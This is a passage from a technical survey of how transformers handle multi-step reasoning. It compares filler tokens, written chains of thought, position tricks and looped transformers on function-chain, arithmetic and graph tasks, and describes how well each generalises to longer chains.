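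Large language models can now benefit from filler tokens without special training, although Pfau and colleagues had earlier found no gain for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on systems of equations. One problem gave ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asked for 3da − 79, which takes four dependent steps with the results 102, 81, 243 and 164. Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gains levelled off as the filler grew longer, and very long filler reduced accuracy.

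Brauer and colleagues studied how DeepSeek V3 used the filler dots by translating its internal states into the tokens they most resembled. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. They conclude that computation over filler resembles an ordinary single pass more than a written derivation. Filler can therefore make a chain that already fits into the layers more reliable, but these results give no reason to expect that it allows more hops than the layers can fit.

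### The cost in tokens

For a chain of 64 functions on 200 entities, with one token for each entity, the options compare as follows:

| Output | Tokens | Hops in each pass |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 1 | 64 |
| Every eighth result | 8 | 8 |
| Every result | 64 | 1 |
| Dots for doubling, then the final result | 12,801 | 64, in about eight layers |

Writing out each intermediate result takes more tokens when the values are longer. In the main experiment of Ramesh and colleagues, each value is a string of six symbols, so the step-by-step format takes 30 tokens for five functions and the direct format takes six.

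Computation grows faster than the number of tokens because each pass attends to the entire text so far. With k function names and one starting value in the prompt, the first pass attends to k + 1 tokens and the last to 2k. The total over all passes is (3k² + k)/2 tokens, which is 6,176 for 64 functions and 24,640 for 128. Doubling the chain length doubles the output but roughly quadruples the attention computation.

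Written results also take more time than the same number of dots. Each pass needs the token from the previous pass, so 64 results require 64 passes in sequence. If the dots are already in the prompt, the model can process them all at once because none depends on an earlier result.

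## Keeping the place when the written chain grows longer

A model that writes out each step needs no more layers for six functions than for five, but it can still get the sixth step wrong. In each pass, it has to find the next function in the prompt, pick out the current value, apply the function and determine whether the chain has ended. Applying a function takes the same work anywhere in the chain, but the model can learn a way of keeping its place that works only at the lengths it trained on.

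### A sixth function after training on five

Suppose a model trained on chains of five functions receives the six-function prompt f g g f g f a. The correct output is c b c d a c. The current value is easy to find because it is always the newest token. The next function is always k tokens before it, where k is the chain length, so in this prompt the distance is six tokens. The distance stays constant because the positions of the current value and the next function both move forward by one token at each step.

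If every training chain had exactly five functions, the model could always find the next function by looking five tokens back. In the longer prompt, the token five places before a is the second function, so the model skips the first. It applies g, g, f, g and f to a, writes d a c b a, and stops after five results, as it always did in training. It applies each of these functions correctly, but its final answer is a instead of c.

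Training on all lengths from one to five rules out this fixed distance. The model could then fit the training data perfectly by learning to count the results it has written, as Merrill and Sabharwal's network does. It could fit the data equally well by learning a separate distance for each of the five lengths, but it would then have no distance for length six.

The position encoding can add another problem. An absolute encoding gives each position its own learned vector. In training, with chains of up to five functions, the prompt and output take at most 11 tokens, while a six-function chain takes 13. The model has to compute the sixth result at position 12, whose vector it never used in training. A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. Distances of six occur in the training texts, but the next function is never that far away, so the model has not learned to attend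 that far back to find it.

### Familiar slots with unfamiliar contents

Models that write out each step can fail at a new chain length even if the text stays the same length. The models of Pruthi and colleagues did well only close to their training length. Yet they always received seven slots, with identity functions filling the unused ones, and always wrote seven results. Their failures therefore cannot be due to untrained positions or to having to stop later than usual. Changing the number of non-identity functions changed how often each function appeared in each slot and next to each of the others.

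Pruthi and colleagues measure this change in module coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a test distribution P and a training distribution Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

where the sum runs over all functions t. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the test contains something that never occurred in training. For chains with s slots, the position-wise shift is the average over the slots:

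D_pos = (1/s) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where Tⱼ is the function in slot j. The pair-wise shift compares how often each function T directly precedes each function T′, counted over all neighbouring slots:

D_pair = KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′)).

Adding real functions raises both numbers. If the six functions and the identities are placed at random in the seven slots, the formulas give these shifts for a test on chains with six real functions:

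| Real functions in each training chain | D_pos | D_pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.79 |

The pair-wise shift grows faster because two non-identity functions are seldom adjacent when most slots hold identities. When a model trains on chains of two, a given pair of different functions is 15 times as common in the test as in training.

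Shorter test chains cause a different problem. A model trained on six real functions has seen one identity per chain, so it has never seen two identities in a row. With five real functions, some test chains contain such a pair, and D_pair is infinite. A single curve of accuracy against distance from the training length does not show this difference.

In some of Pruthi and colleagues' tests, the models trained on chains of six functions, the maximum in the design, so every other length was shorter. They also state that they do not test length generalisation, because their prompts have a fixed length. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about chains longer than K. An experiment on extrapolation should report results for longer and shorter test chains separately.

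### How accuracy falls with coverage

The coverage shift and the number of real functions change together in these tests, so a correlation with accuracy does not show which one lowers it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also varied the coverage while keeping the number of functions fixed. At each slot, training favoured half of the functions and the test favoured the other half. At the strongest setting, a favoured function had 220 times the sampling weight of an unfavoured one.

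Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos rose in both the step-by-step and direct formats. Step-by-step models with absolute encodings were more sensitive to the shift than those with relative encodings, especially on random bijections. This fits the example above, since an absolute encoding makes it easy to tie a function to a slot. The models with relative encodings also generalised from fewer distinct training chains.

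When the functions were bijections, which functions were adjacent affected accuracy less than where they appeared in the chain. Accuracy stayed high as the pair-wise shift (D_pair) increased, and fell only in the extreme case where some test pairs were missing from training. On the string operations, accuracy fell as the shift increased. The researchers attribute this to composition equivalence, which lets even step-by-step models learn shortcuts. On these operations, models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results followed by the right final answer, so a test should score every written result.

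A strong preference for certain slots also makes chains repeat. In a sample of 360 chains, the number of different ones fell from 360 to 50. To separate the effect of this repetition from that of the coverage shift, Pruthi and colleagues trained more models on equally few different chains, but without the shift. Correcting for repetition made almost no difference for bijections, so the shift itself caused most of the decline. For string operations, the correction reduced the shift's effect, but it remained significant.

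### Written reasoning in two other experiments

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DataAlchemy, a test environment in which models transform short strings of letters. One function moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter of the string to the end. The main experiments used models trained from scratch, so no test item could have leaked into the training data.

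To test the effect of the number of steps, the researchers mixed chains of different lengths, such as one, two and three functions, and varied the proportions while keeping the amount of data constant. A larger share of one-step chains improved one-step accuracy and lowered two-step accuracy. The models failed on lengths that were missing from training. Models with 62,000 to three billion parameters behaved similarly, as did the pretrained models Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

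This is a severe test, because a model trained on a single length gets no examples of the length varying. The published examples also contain a possible confound. In training, the answer to a one-function problem comes right after the function, but the test example first inserts a marker that opens the intermediate steps. The model then has to write intermediate steps for a problem that has none, which may explain some failures on shorter chains.

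A related experiment changed the length of the strings. Models trained on four-letter strings had learned a fixed output length, so they failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to produce four.

In an extreme case of missing pair coverage from DataAlchemy, one model trained on three of the four possible pairs of the two functions. The missing pair used the letter-moving function twice, though the model had seen that function in both positions. On this pair, it wrote the correct intermediate step every time but the correct final answer only 0.01% of the time. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models had no such difficulty with new pairs from a set of six functions, perhaps because their training contained many more combinations. In DataAlchemy, the model generally learned the missing kind of chain quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning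 data.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested longer reasoning on PITA, a dataset of over 23 million logical statements with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They fine-tuned pretrained models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. One group of models wrote a proof before answering "true" or "false", and the other answered directly. The researchers compared them on four kinds of statement:

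| Statements | Variety | Length of proofs | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Very high | Relatively short | Usually the models that wrote proofs |
| Only "if … then" | High | Relatively short | Usually the models that wrote proofs |
| Finding a statement in a list joined by "or" | Lowest | Shorter than for the pigeonhole problems | Usually the direct models |
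| Pigeonhole problems | Low | Longest | The direct models, by up to 50 percentage points |

The pigeonhole problems are about whether pigeons can fit into too few holes, and their proofs can grow exponentially. The gap was largest for a seven-billion-parameter model. The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong "true" or "false" answers, but they often failed to finish.

The direct models could have achieved these results through a shortcut, without working through the longer proofs internally, because there were only two possible answers and the score counted the answer rather than the proof. A separate check also showed that a correct answer did not always come with a valid proof. Writing a proof is harder than following a listed chain, since the model has to choose each step and sometimes backtrack. But the problem of stopping carries over to function chains, because a model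 can get many individual steps right and still never reach an answer.

### When a step looks the same at any length

Data on short chains cannot determine how a model should handle longer ones. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, prove a simple version of this point. For any function of up to N tokens, infinitely many functions of more than N tokens agree with it on the shorter inputs. Something in the model, the training method or the format therefore has to favour the right function.

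Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* that this preference comes from simplicity. They use RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those that transformers learn easily. They conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that only work on short inputs. Counting to a specific position is awkward in RASP-L because the language restricts arithmetic with position numbers.

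Xiao and Liu give a more concrete condition on the written steps, which they call (n, r)-consistency. Each element that a step writes must be determinable from at most n windows of r neighbouring elements. This must hold wherever the windows are and however long the problem is. If a format meets the condition, there is an n-layer transformer that carries out every step correctly at any length. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this transformer.

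The format that lists only results does not meet the condition. Suppose a prompt has 100 copies of f, one g and another 100 copies of f, followed by the starting letter a. After 100 results, the current value is a again and the next function is g, which gives d. If four more copies of f are added before the g, the value after 100 results is still a, but the next function is f, which gives c. Every window of up to 100 elements in the first text also occurs in the second, so no set of such windows can determine which letter comes next. With longer runs of f, the same is true of larger windows.

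Addition has the same problem. In 123 + 567, the tens digit of the sum is 9 (2 + 6 plus the carried 1). The windows 123 and 567 also occur in 12342 + 45678, where the tens digit of the sum is 2. Xiao and Liu solve this by adding a second line under the numbers, with markers for the two digits to add and the place for the result. The model moves the markers as part of each step.

They trained transformers on several kinds of arithmetic, and tested them on longer problems:

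| Task | Format | Longest training problem | Longest test problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even | With a marker | 7 digits | 99 digits | 100% |
| Addition | Without markers | 7 digits | 20 digits | Fails to generalise |
| Addition | With markers | 7 digits | 20 digits | 100% |
| Multiplication | Without markers | 5 digits | 10 digits | Poor |
| Multiplication | With markers | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100% |

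Each test set also contained short problems, so a middling score would be weak evidence of how the model did on the longest ones, though a perfect score means the model solved them all. The model made errors on even longer problems.

These experiments varied more than the format. For addition and multiplication, the models with markers had six layers, some of which could attend only to a small window, while the models without markers had three. For multiplication, the models with markers also received extra training. The comparison therefore supports the combination of markers and local attention, but it does not show how much the markers help on their own.

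### Repeating the remaining functions

Function chains can meet Xiao and Liu's condition without markers if each step rewrites the rest of the problem. The table returns to the six-function chain and the model trained on up to five. In the right-hand column, the current value comes first and the remaining functions follow it:

| Step | Results only | Remaining functions repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | f g g f g f a | a f g g f g f |
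| 1 | c | c g g f g f |
| 2 | b | b g f g f |
| 3 | c | c f g f |
| 4 | d | d g f |
| 5 | a | a f |
| 6 | c | c |

If the model writes only the result of each step, it has to look back at the prompt before every step and find its place in the list. If it also repeats the remaining functions on each line, the next function always comes right after the current value, and the chain ends when none are left. After the first step, the new line is a five-function problem of the kind the model saw in training.

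If each step replaces the previous line and leaves blanks where it removes something, a window of three elements is enough to determine each element of the next line. A function directly after a value becomes the result of applying it to that value. A value directly before a function becomes a blank, and everything else stays the same. The format is then (1, 3)-consistent, so the theorem guarantees that a one-layer transformer can do every step. Xiao and Liu's models work this way, receiving only the current line and producing the whole next one.

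An ordinary language model keeps the old lines in its text and writes the new one token by token, so its task again depends partly on length. To complete the first step in the example, it has to copy five functions, but in training it never had to copy more than four. It could look in the old line for the function name it just wrote and copy the name after it, but this fails if names repeat. In the list g g f g f, one g is followed by another g and two are followed by an f, so knowing that the last name was g isn't enough to determine the next one.

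With absolute position encodings, repeating the functions at each step can make extrapolation harder because it adds more positions the model never saw in training. The prompt and steps for a six-function chain take 28 tokens, compared with 21 for a five-function chain, so seven positions are new. Without the repetition, only two would be. Deleting each old line before the next step avoids this growth. The first line of a very long chain would still be longer than any in training, so the model also needs a local rule for copying.

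The training examples also have to vary in length. DataAlchemy's published examples repeat the remaining functions after each step, but its models still failed on lengths missing from training. A format can let a model learn a rule that works at every length, but a model trained only on pairs of functions can fit its data without learning that rule.

### A proof that includes training

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that gradient descent can find a step that works on chains longer than those in training. Their prompts label each value with a variable. Applying f and then g to a is written "m = f(r), t = g(m), r = a", and the model continues with "m = c, t = b", where c is f(a) and b is g(c). At each step, attention selects the clause with the current variable on its right-hand side, which gives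 the next function regardless of the order of the clauses or the number of steps so far.

The transformer in the proof has one layer and no position encoding. Its feed-forward part first learns to apply a function in one-step problems, and its attention then learns to find the right clause in two-step problems. Each chain draws its variable names at random from a large set, so the model learns to match any name. But a chain uses each name only once, so the names can run out.

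How far the model generalises depends on the functions. In the easier case, exactly one function leads from any given value to any other, as with moves around a circle. Training on chains of one and two steps is then enough for the model to handle chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If the functions are all the permutations of a small set, the proof guarantees generalisation only to chains twice as long as those in training.

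Experiments with a one-layer transformer showed the same difference. After training on chains of five steps, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 160 steps when the functions were moves around a circle of six values. When the functions were all 120 permutations of five values, it handled chains only a few times longer than those in training. The models had to continue from their own results, and a chain counted as correct only if every value the model wrote was right.

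The limit comes from attention, which spreads over more clauses as the text grows. Suppose, as a simplification, that attention gives the right clause 100 times as much weight as each of the others. The right clause then receives 92% of the attention among ten clauses, but only 24% among the 320 clauses of a 160-step chain. If it gets 10,000 times as much weight as each of the others, the shares are 99.9% and 97%. A model can therefore answer every training chain correctly and still not focus its attention sharply enough for a long one.

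Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of functions to distracting clauses, which are wrong clauses that happen to give the right next value. Of the 120 permutations, 24 take a given value to a given next one, so attending to a wrong clause often does no harm, and training sharpens attention less. But this count alone cannot explain their experiment, because a random move around the circle gives the right value almost as often (one time in six) as a random permutation (one time in five). The proof also relies on a difference in the feed-forward part, which for permutations responds much more strongly to the function than to the current value. This makes balancing attention between the two harder.

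These results also challenge the RASP-L conjecture. The same short program solves both tasks by finding the matching clause, applying its function and writing the result, yet the model generalises much further on one task than on the other. The conjecture could still hold if program length includes lookup tables, since the permutations need 600 entries and the moves around the circle only 36. Even then, it would have to explain how far a model generalises as well as whether it does.

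Further training can remove the limit for permutations. Huang and colleagues used the model trained on five steps to label chains of ten, retrained it on its own answers, and repeated this for 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, although it had been given correct answers only for chains of five. The method works because each model already solves chains twice as long as those it trained on; otherwise, the next round would train it on wrong answers.

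### Index labels and random positions

A simpler way to label the functions is to number them. The prompt becomes 1 f 2 g 3 g 4 f 5 g 6 f a, and the model writes 1 c 2 b 3 c and so on. To continue after 3 c, it must produce the label 4 and find it in the prompt. This replaces counting with matching, but if the numbers always start at 1 and K is 5, the label 6 never appears in training. Starting each training chain at a random number solves this. Chains numbered 41 to 45 and 42 to 46, for example, teach the model labels and transitions that it can later use in a longer chain.

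Position encodings allow a similar approach. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) assign the tokens of a short training text increasing position numbers drawn at random from a much larger range. An 11-token text might receive numbers between 1 and 100, so training covers the position vectors that longer texts will need. The random gaps also keep the model from relying on a fixed distance. But the position numbers do not mark the next function, so in the results-only format the model still has to count to find it.

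Position coupling, which Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) developed for arithmetic, gives related tokens the same position number. In a function chain, the first function would share a number with the starting value, the second function with the first result, and so on. Ramesh and colleagues' one-layer construction uses the same kind of matching pairs. If the position numbers start at a random point in each training example, the model can learn to match many more numbers than a single training chain contains. But the experimenter has to know in advance which tokens belong together, which is easy for a listed chain and much harder for a proof.

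The choice of format also affects the length of the output. For a chain of 64 functions with one token per value, function and label, the main options compare as follows:

| Output | Tokens written | What has to work at new lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 64 | Counting, or matching positions |
| Results with index labels | 128 | Producing the next label and finding it in the prompt |
| Remaining functions repeated | 2,080 | Copying a longer list |

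## Running the same layers more times at test time

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, gets extra steps within one forward pass, without writing any tokens. It sends the output of its last layer back into its first layer and reruns the whole block as many times as the experimenter chooses before it answers. Every hop can therefore use the same copy of each function, which avoids the problem of copies missing from later layers.

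### One block, used repeatedly

If the block has L layers and runs R times, the signal passes through L × R layers, but the model stores weights for only L. R is not part of the weights, so an experimenter can train with R = 8 and test with R = 12.

Suppose the block can do one lookup per loop, and the prompt is a f g f g, with the starting letter first. Each function name takes its input from the position to its left. The table shows the correct values present after each loop, with a dash where the input is not ready yet:

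| Loop | First f | First g | Second f | Second g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | – | – | – |
| 2 | c | b | – | – |
| 3 | c | b | a | – |
| 4 | c | b | a | d |

A model that learned this procedure on pairs, with two loops, would need only two more loops to answer a chain of four.

Sharing weights across loops does not guarantee that a transformer can handle longer chains by running more loops. Each position has to retain its function name until that function is applied, and a finished result has to stay intact through the remaining loops. The block also has to process its own output as reliably after the tenth loop as after the second, which training with few loops does not test.

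### From Universal Transformers to the Neural Data Router

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied one shared block repeatedly, with the number of loops varying by position. It used adaptive computation time (ACT), which Alex Graves had developed for recurrent networks. At every loop, the model computes a halting probability for each position, and the position stops when its probabilities add up to nearly 1. When the model answered questions about short stories, positions ran for an average of 2.3 loops if the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 if it depended on two and 3.8 if it depended on three.

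*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) points out that many later researchers dropped the halting mechanism but kept the name "Universal Transformer". Two baselines with that name can therefore behave quite differently.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, tested shared layers on the table-lookup task. They used nine random bijections on eight symbols, trained on chains of one to five functions in the direct format, and tested on chains of nine and ten. Sharing the weights was not enough. The researchers had to add a copy gate, which lets a position pass through a layer unchanged, and geometric attention, which favours the nearest match. Random guessing scores 12.5%:

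| Model, all with shared layers | Starting symbol first | Starting symbol last |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13% | 12% |
| Relative positions | 23% | 13% |
| Relative positions and copy gate | 99% | 19% |
| Geometric attention, no gate | 16% | 15% |
| Geometric attention and copy gate (the Neural Data Router) | 100% | 100% |

The gate lets a position wait until its input is ready. The third model still failed when the starting symbol came last, because the network always reads its answer from the last position. In that order, the result is near the start of the prompt, and its distance from the last position grows with the length of the chain. The model had learned particular distances, much like the step-by-step models that look a fixed number of tokens back.

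Accuracy on the long chains also depended on the number of layers. With 14 or 12 layers, it was perfect or nearly perfect. With 10, it dropped to 75% in one order and 62% in the other, and with 8 it was below 25%, although the network still solved every chain of training length. This pattern is consistent with the network using one layer per function plus about two more for other work.

With only eight symbols, different chains may have the same overall effect, which a network could use as a shortcut. This is unlikely to explain the result here, because the 8-layer network had the same training data and could not use the shortcut. In one example that Csordás and colleagues inspected, the gates also opened one after another along the chain.

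On table lookup, the network ran the same number of layers in training and testing, so its success did not depend on adding loops. It did run more loops at test time on ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of digits. It trained with 20 loops on problems with up to five levels of nesting, then ran 24 loops on problems with seven and eight levels and answered 99% of them correctly.

### More loops reach more hops

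Kohli and colleagues mainly varied the number of loops. Their model loops a block of four layers and has no position encoding. It answers in the direct format on the dataset of 200 entities and ten random bijections, which blocks the suffix shortcut.

Training followed a curriculum. The model started with the 2,000 single facts and 15,000 two-hop questions. Once it answered 95% of held-out two-hop questions correctly, the researchers added 15,000 three-hop questions, then four-hop questions, and so on. They kept the earlier questions in the training data so that the model would not forget them. Training ended when the model could no longer reach 95%, so the training length, K, depended on each model's performance.

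Models with more loops got further through the curriculum. With R = 6 (24 layers in total), the model reached 13 hops, and with R = 8 (32 layers) it reached 16, or about two layers per hop. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned fewer hops than looped models of the same total depth and did not extrapolate.

With the same number of loops as in training, accuracy of the looped models also fell beyond K. Running more loops recovered part of the loss. To separate the effect of loops from that of longer training chains, the researchers also trained models on the same data, with at most 12 hops:

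| Loops in training | Longest training chain | Longest chain reached with more loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |
| 6, same data | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8, same data | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| Varying up to 8, same data | 12 hops | 19 hops |

In a related summary, Kohli and colleagues count a chain length as reached at 60% accuracy, so these figures do not imply near-perfect answers at the longest lengths. Extra loops helped only models that had trained with more than four loops. A model trained with few loops may fit several hops into each loop in a way that does not work when repeated, though the experiments do not establish this as the cause.

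In the last row, the number of loops varied randomly between 2 and 8 from one training batch to the next. This model averaged about four loops in training, roughly half as many as the model with R = 8, yet it reached the same length. A model with R fixed at 4 did not extrapolate at all, so the average number of loops cannot explain the result. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the maximum number of loops in training determines how far a model can extrapolate. Under the full curriculum, the model trained with a varying number of loops learned longer chains and extrapolated further than any model with a fixed number.

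In a follow-up, they trained models with a maximum of 8, 12 or 16 loops and blocks of four, six or eight layers, then divided the longest chain each model could answer by the longest it had learned in training. This ratio rose as the curriculum went on, but neither more loops nor larger blocks raised it consistently. Training with more loops seems to help up to about eight, but there is no evidence that adding more beyond that keeps increasing how far models extrapolate.

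### A long wait for the first hops

The model with a varying number of loops needed more than 1.3 million training steps before it could answer chains of up to four hops. After that, it needed fewer than 8,000 steps for each additional hop up to 19. A model that had already learned long chains could pass 90% accuracy on the next length in as few as 50 steps when training continued on that length only.

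The looped model needed more than a million training steps to learn four-hop questions, so a shorter run would have suggested that it could not learn them. Ordinary transformers needed several times more training questions for each additional hop, but 15,000 questions per length were enough for the looped model. The dataset has two million possible four-hop questions and 200 trillion possible 12-hop questions. The model can have seen only a tiny share of the longer ones, so it had probably learned a step it could repeat.

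Kohli and colleagues tested whether one shared copy of the facts removes the problem of missing copies. They repeated the two-hop test of Wang, Yue and colleagues, keeping 5% of the facts out of the training questions. An ordinary transformer again never combined two of these held-out facts, but a four-layer block with two loops began to do so, and more loops made it learn faster. The looped model gained this ability long after it could answer new questions about the other facts.

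*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a weaker result on a similar task, with a plain looped transformer whose accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on facts that training had never combined. Its training data had two questions requiring two hops for each fact available for combining, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment. That ratio mattered for ordinary transformers and may matter here, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

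### Graph reachability

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tested a one-layer block on a different kind of chain. The model gets a network of nodes joined by one-way links and must decide whether a path leads from one given node to another. Attention can reach only directly linked nodes, so information moves at most one link per loop, and a path of N hops needs at least N loops.

Chen trained the model on paths of one to five hops with five to eight loops and tested it on up to 12 hops. Random guessing scores 50%:

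| Model | 6 hops | 8 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 77% | Chance | Chance |
| Universal Transformer with ACT | 96–99.6% | Chance | Chance |
| Looped transformer | 100% | 100% | Chance |

The looped model's accuracy dropped to chance when it ran one loop fewer than the number of hops. This sharp drop is good evidence that the model followed the links rather than guessing from general features of the network.

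The comparison with the ordinary transformer is less clear. That model had 0.8 million parameters, enough for about six layers the size of the looped block. If it used the same restriction on attention, information could not travel eight links through it. It would then fail at 8 hops because it had too few layers, regardless of what it had learned in training.

The looped model's failure at 10 hops was related to its width. With a width of 256 values per position instead of 128, it scored 84%. With 384, all five training runs scored between 88% and 100%. Accuracy on 12-hop paths was still at chance with a width of 256, so the extra width let the model follow longer paths but did not remove the limit.

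Chen also removed a gate that mixes each loop's result with the previous state. At the start of training, this gate keeps 88% of the previous state, which helps the training signal pass back through many loops. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the longer paths only from 75% to 71%, but individual runs then ranged from 62% to 76%, compared with a variation of about 0.2 percentage points with the gate.

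Looping did not help extrapolation on every task. On nested true-or-false expressions and on family relations described in text, ordinary transformers with four to six times as many parameters matched the looped model or beat it by up to two points. The expressions had at most eight levels of nesting in training and up to 14 in testing.

### What each loop should predict

In these experiments, the model is trained only on its answer after the last loop. Training every loop to produce the final answer can reduce accuracy. When Chen gave this per-loop loss a tenth of the weight in training, accuracy at 10 hops fell from 84% to chance.

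The cause was that training rewarded the model for guessing early, and it did not learn to pass information over long distances. After a single loop, it scored 69% on 12-hop questions, although no information could have travelled from one end of the path to the other. It had to be using some general feature of the network, such as the number of links.

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each loop a target it could reach. Loop 1 had to predict the result of the first step, loop 2 the result of the second, and so on. They looped the middle eight of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5, an open language model with half a billion parameters. After every loop, they rescaled the internal state to the size it had after the first loop, because small changes in size add up over hundreds of loops.

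The task was to follow objects in five boxes through a series of swaps, and the training examples had at most 32 moves. On sequences of 512 moves, 16 times the longest training example, the model placed all five objects correctly 95.5% of the time. When the same language model was instead trained to write out the contents of the boxes after every move, it was perfect within its training range but scored 0.8% at 512 moves, no better than random guessing.

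Both parts of the method mattered. In a version of the task where training examples had at most 16 moves, models without the rescaling got little further than twice the training length. Models that received only final answers reached about twice that length or less in most variants, though the best run reached eight times. Kohli and colleagues' models, which also trained on final answers, reached about one and a half times their own training length.

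Step-by-step targets require the intermediate results as training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating the beginning of each problem as a shorter problem. For example, the model's answer to the first five moves becomes the target for loop 5 on the full sequence. When asked about one box, this version scored 85% at 16 times the training length, compared with 20% for guessing.

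Results still varied greatly between runs. For each of the larger versions of Qwen2.5, the best of three runs was perfect at 16 times the training length, but the averages were only 58–81%. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports similar variation on binary addition, where some runs worked far beyond the training length and others failed soon after it. Kohli and colleagues made training steadier by setting some weights to zero at the start, so that each loop initially changes nothing. With ordinary starting values, five runs of the same model ranged from no extrapolation to clear gains, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a looped model can extrapolate.

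### When extra loops do harm

A model that solves a long chain in 12 loops may lose the answer if it runs for 30. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). Some of their recurrent networks solved mazes larger than those in training, then lost the solution as the iterations continued. Feeding the original problem back in at every iteration prevented this, but Kohli and colleagues found that it did not eliminate overthinking in their looped transformers.

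The margin is the score of the correct entity minus the score of the strongest wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. As loops were added, the margin rose to a peak and then declined for both short and long chains. Longer chains had lower peaks, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. This limits how much extra loops can help, because the chains that need the most loops can also tolerate the least decline.

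The margin declined much more slowly in the model trained with a varying number of loops. Even so, in the main experiment, running that model for more than 15 loops did not further improve its performance on longer chains.

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove how such a decline can arise in a simplified model that has to decide which nodes of a network are connected. The model's state mixes a part that contains information about the network with a part that treats all pairs of nodes alike. Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread.

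If training stops after K loops, some information has not spread far enough, and the first part still contains errors. The model reduces its average error by giving that part slightly less weight. At test time, the reduction compounds. After t loops, the weight is γ^((3^t − 1)/2), where γ is a number just below 1 that training determines. Suppose training with three loops leads to a weight of 0.9. Further loops then give:

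| Loops | Steps over which information has spread | Weight of the network information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.0001 |

The model misses distant connections if it runs too few loops, but too many loops make all pairs look alike, so it predicts connections that do not exist. In one experiment, a block trained with three loops on four-node paths solved 16-node paths with six loops but failed with fewer or more.

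More loops in training leave fewer errors to compensate for, so γ moves closer to 1 and the useful range widens. But training with many loops can stall. From one starting point, models with up to four loops learned the task, while models with six or eight hardly improved. The proof covers a transformer with simpler attention and no feed-forward layers, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether other tasks behave the same way. The margins in Kohli and colleagues' models rise and fall similarly, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

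### Deciding when to stop

When the prompt lists every function in the chain, an experimenter can count them and set the number of loops accordingly. For most real questions, nobody knows the number of hops in advance, so the model needs a rule for when to stop looping.

ACT penalizes long computations during training, which can teach a model to stop too soon. In Chen's Universal Transformer, the number of loops at the two nodes in question rose only from about 3 for one-hop paths to 4.5 for paths of 8 to 12 hops. The model had learned how long to run on its training problems and barely adjusted to longer ones. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that adding ACT or a related method to a model whose other weights were kept fixed made it stop after one loop every time, at every penalty strength tested.

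Another option is to stop when the output barely changes, as measured by a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities after two successive loops. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stops the loops too early. On a long chain, the output may hardly change for several loops because the useful information has not reached the last position.

They therefore added a second condition based on entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

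H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The model stops at the first loop t for which both conditions hold:

KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) < 0.01 and H(p_t) < 3.00.

If all 200 entities are equally likely, the entropy is ln 200, or about 5.3. An output that stays close to this state meets the first condition but not the second, so the model continues. The entropy threshold of 3.00 is still loose, since it corresponds to an even choice among about 20 entities. The number of loops matched the number of hops better with both conditions than with the first alone, and the answers were better overall. The right thresholds probably depend on the number of possible answers, so another experiment would need its own.

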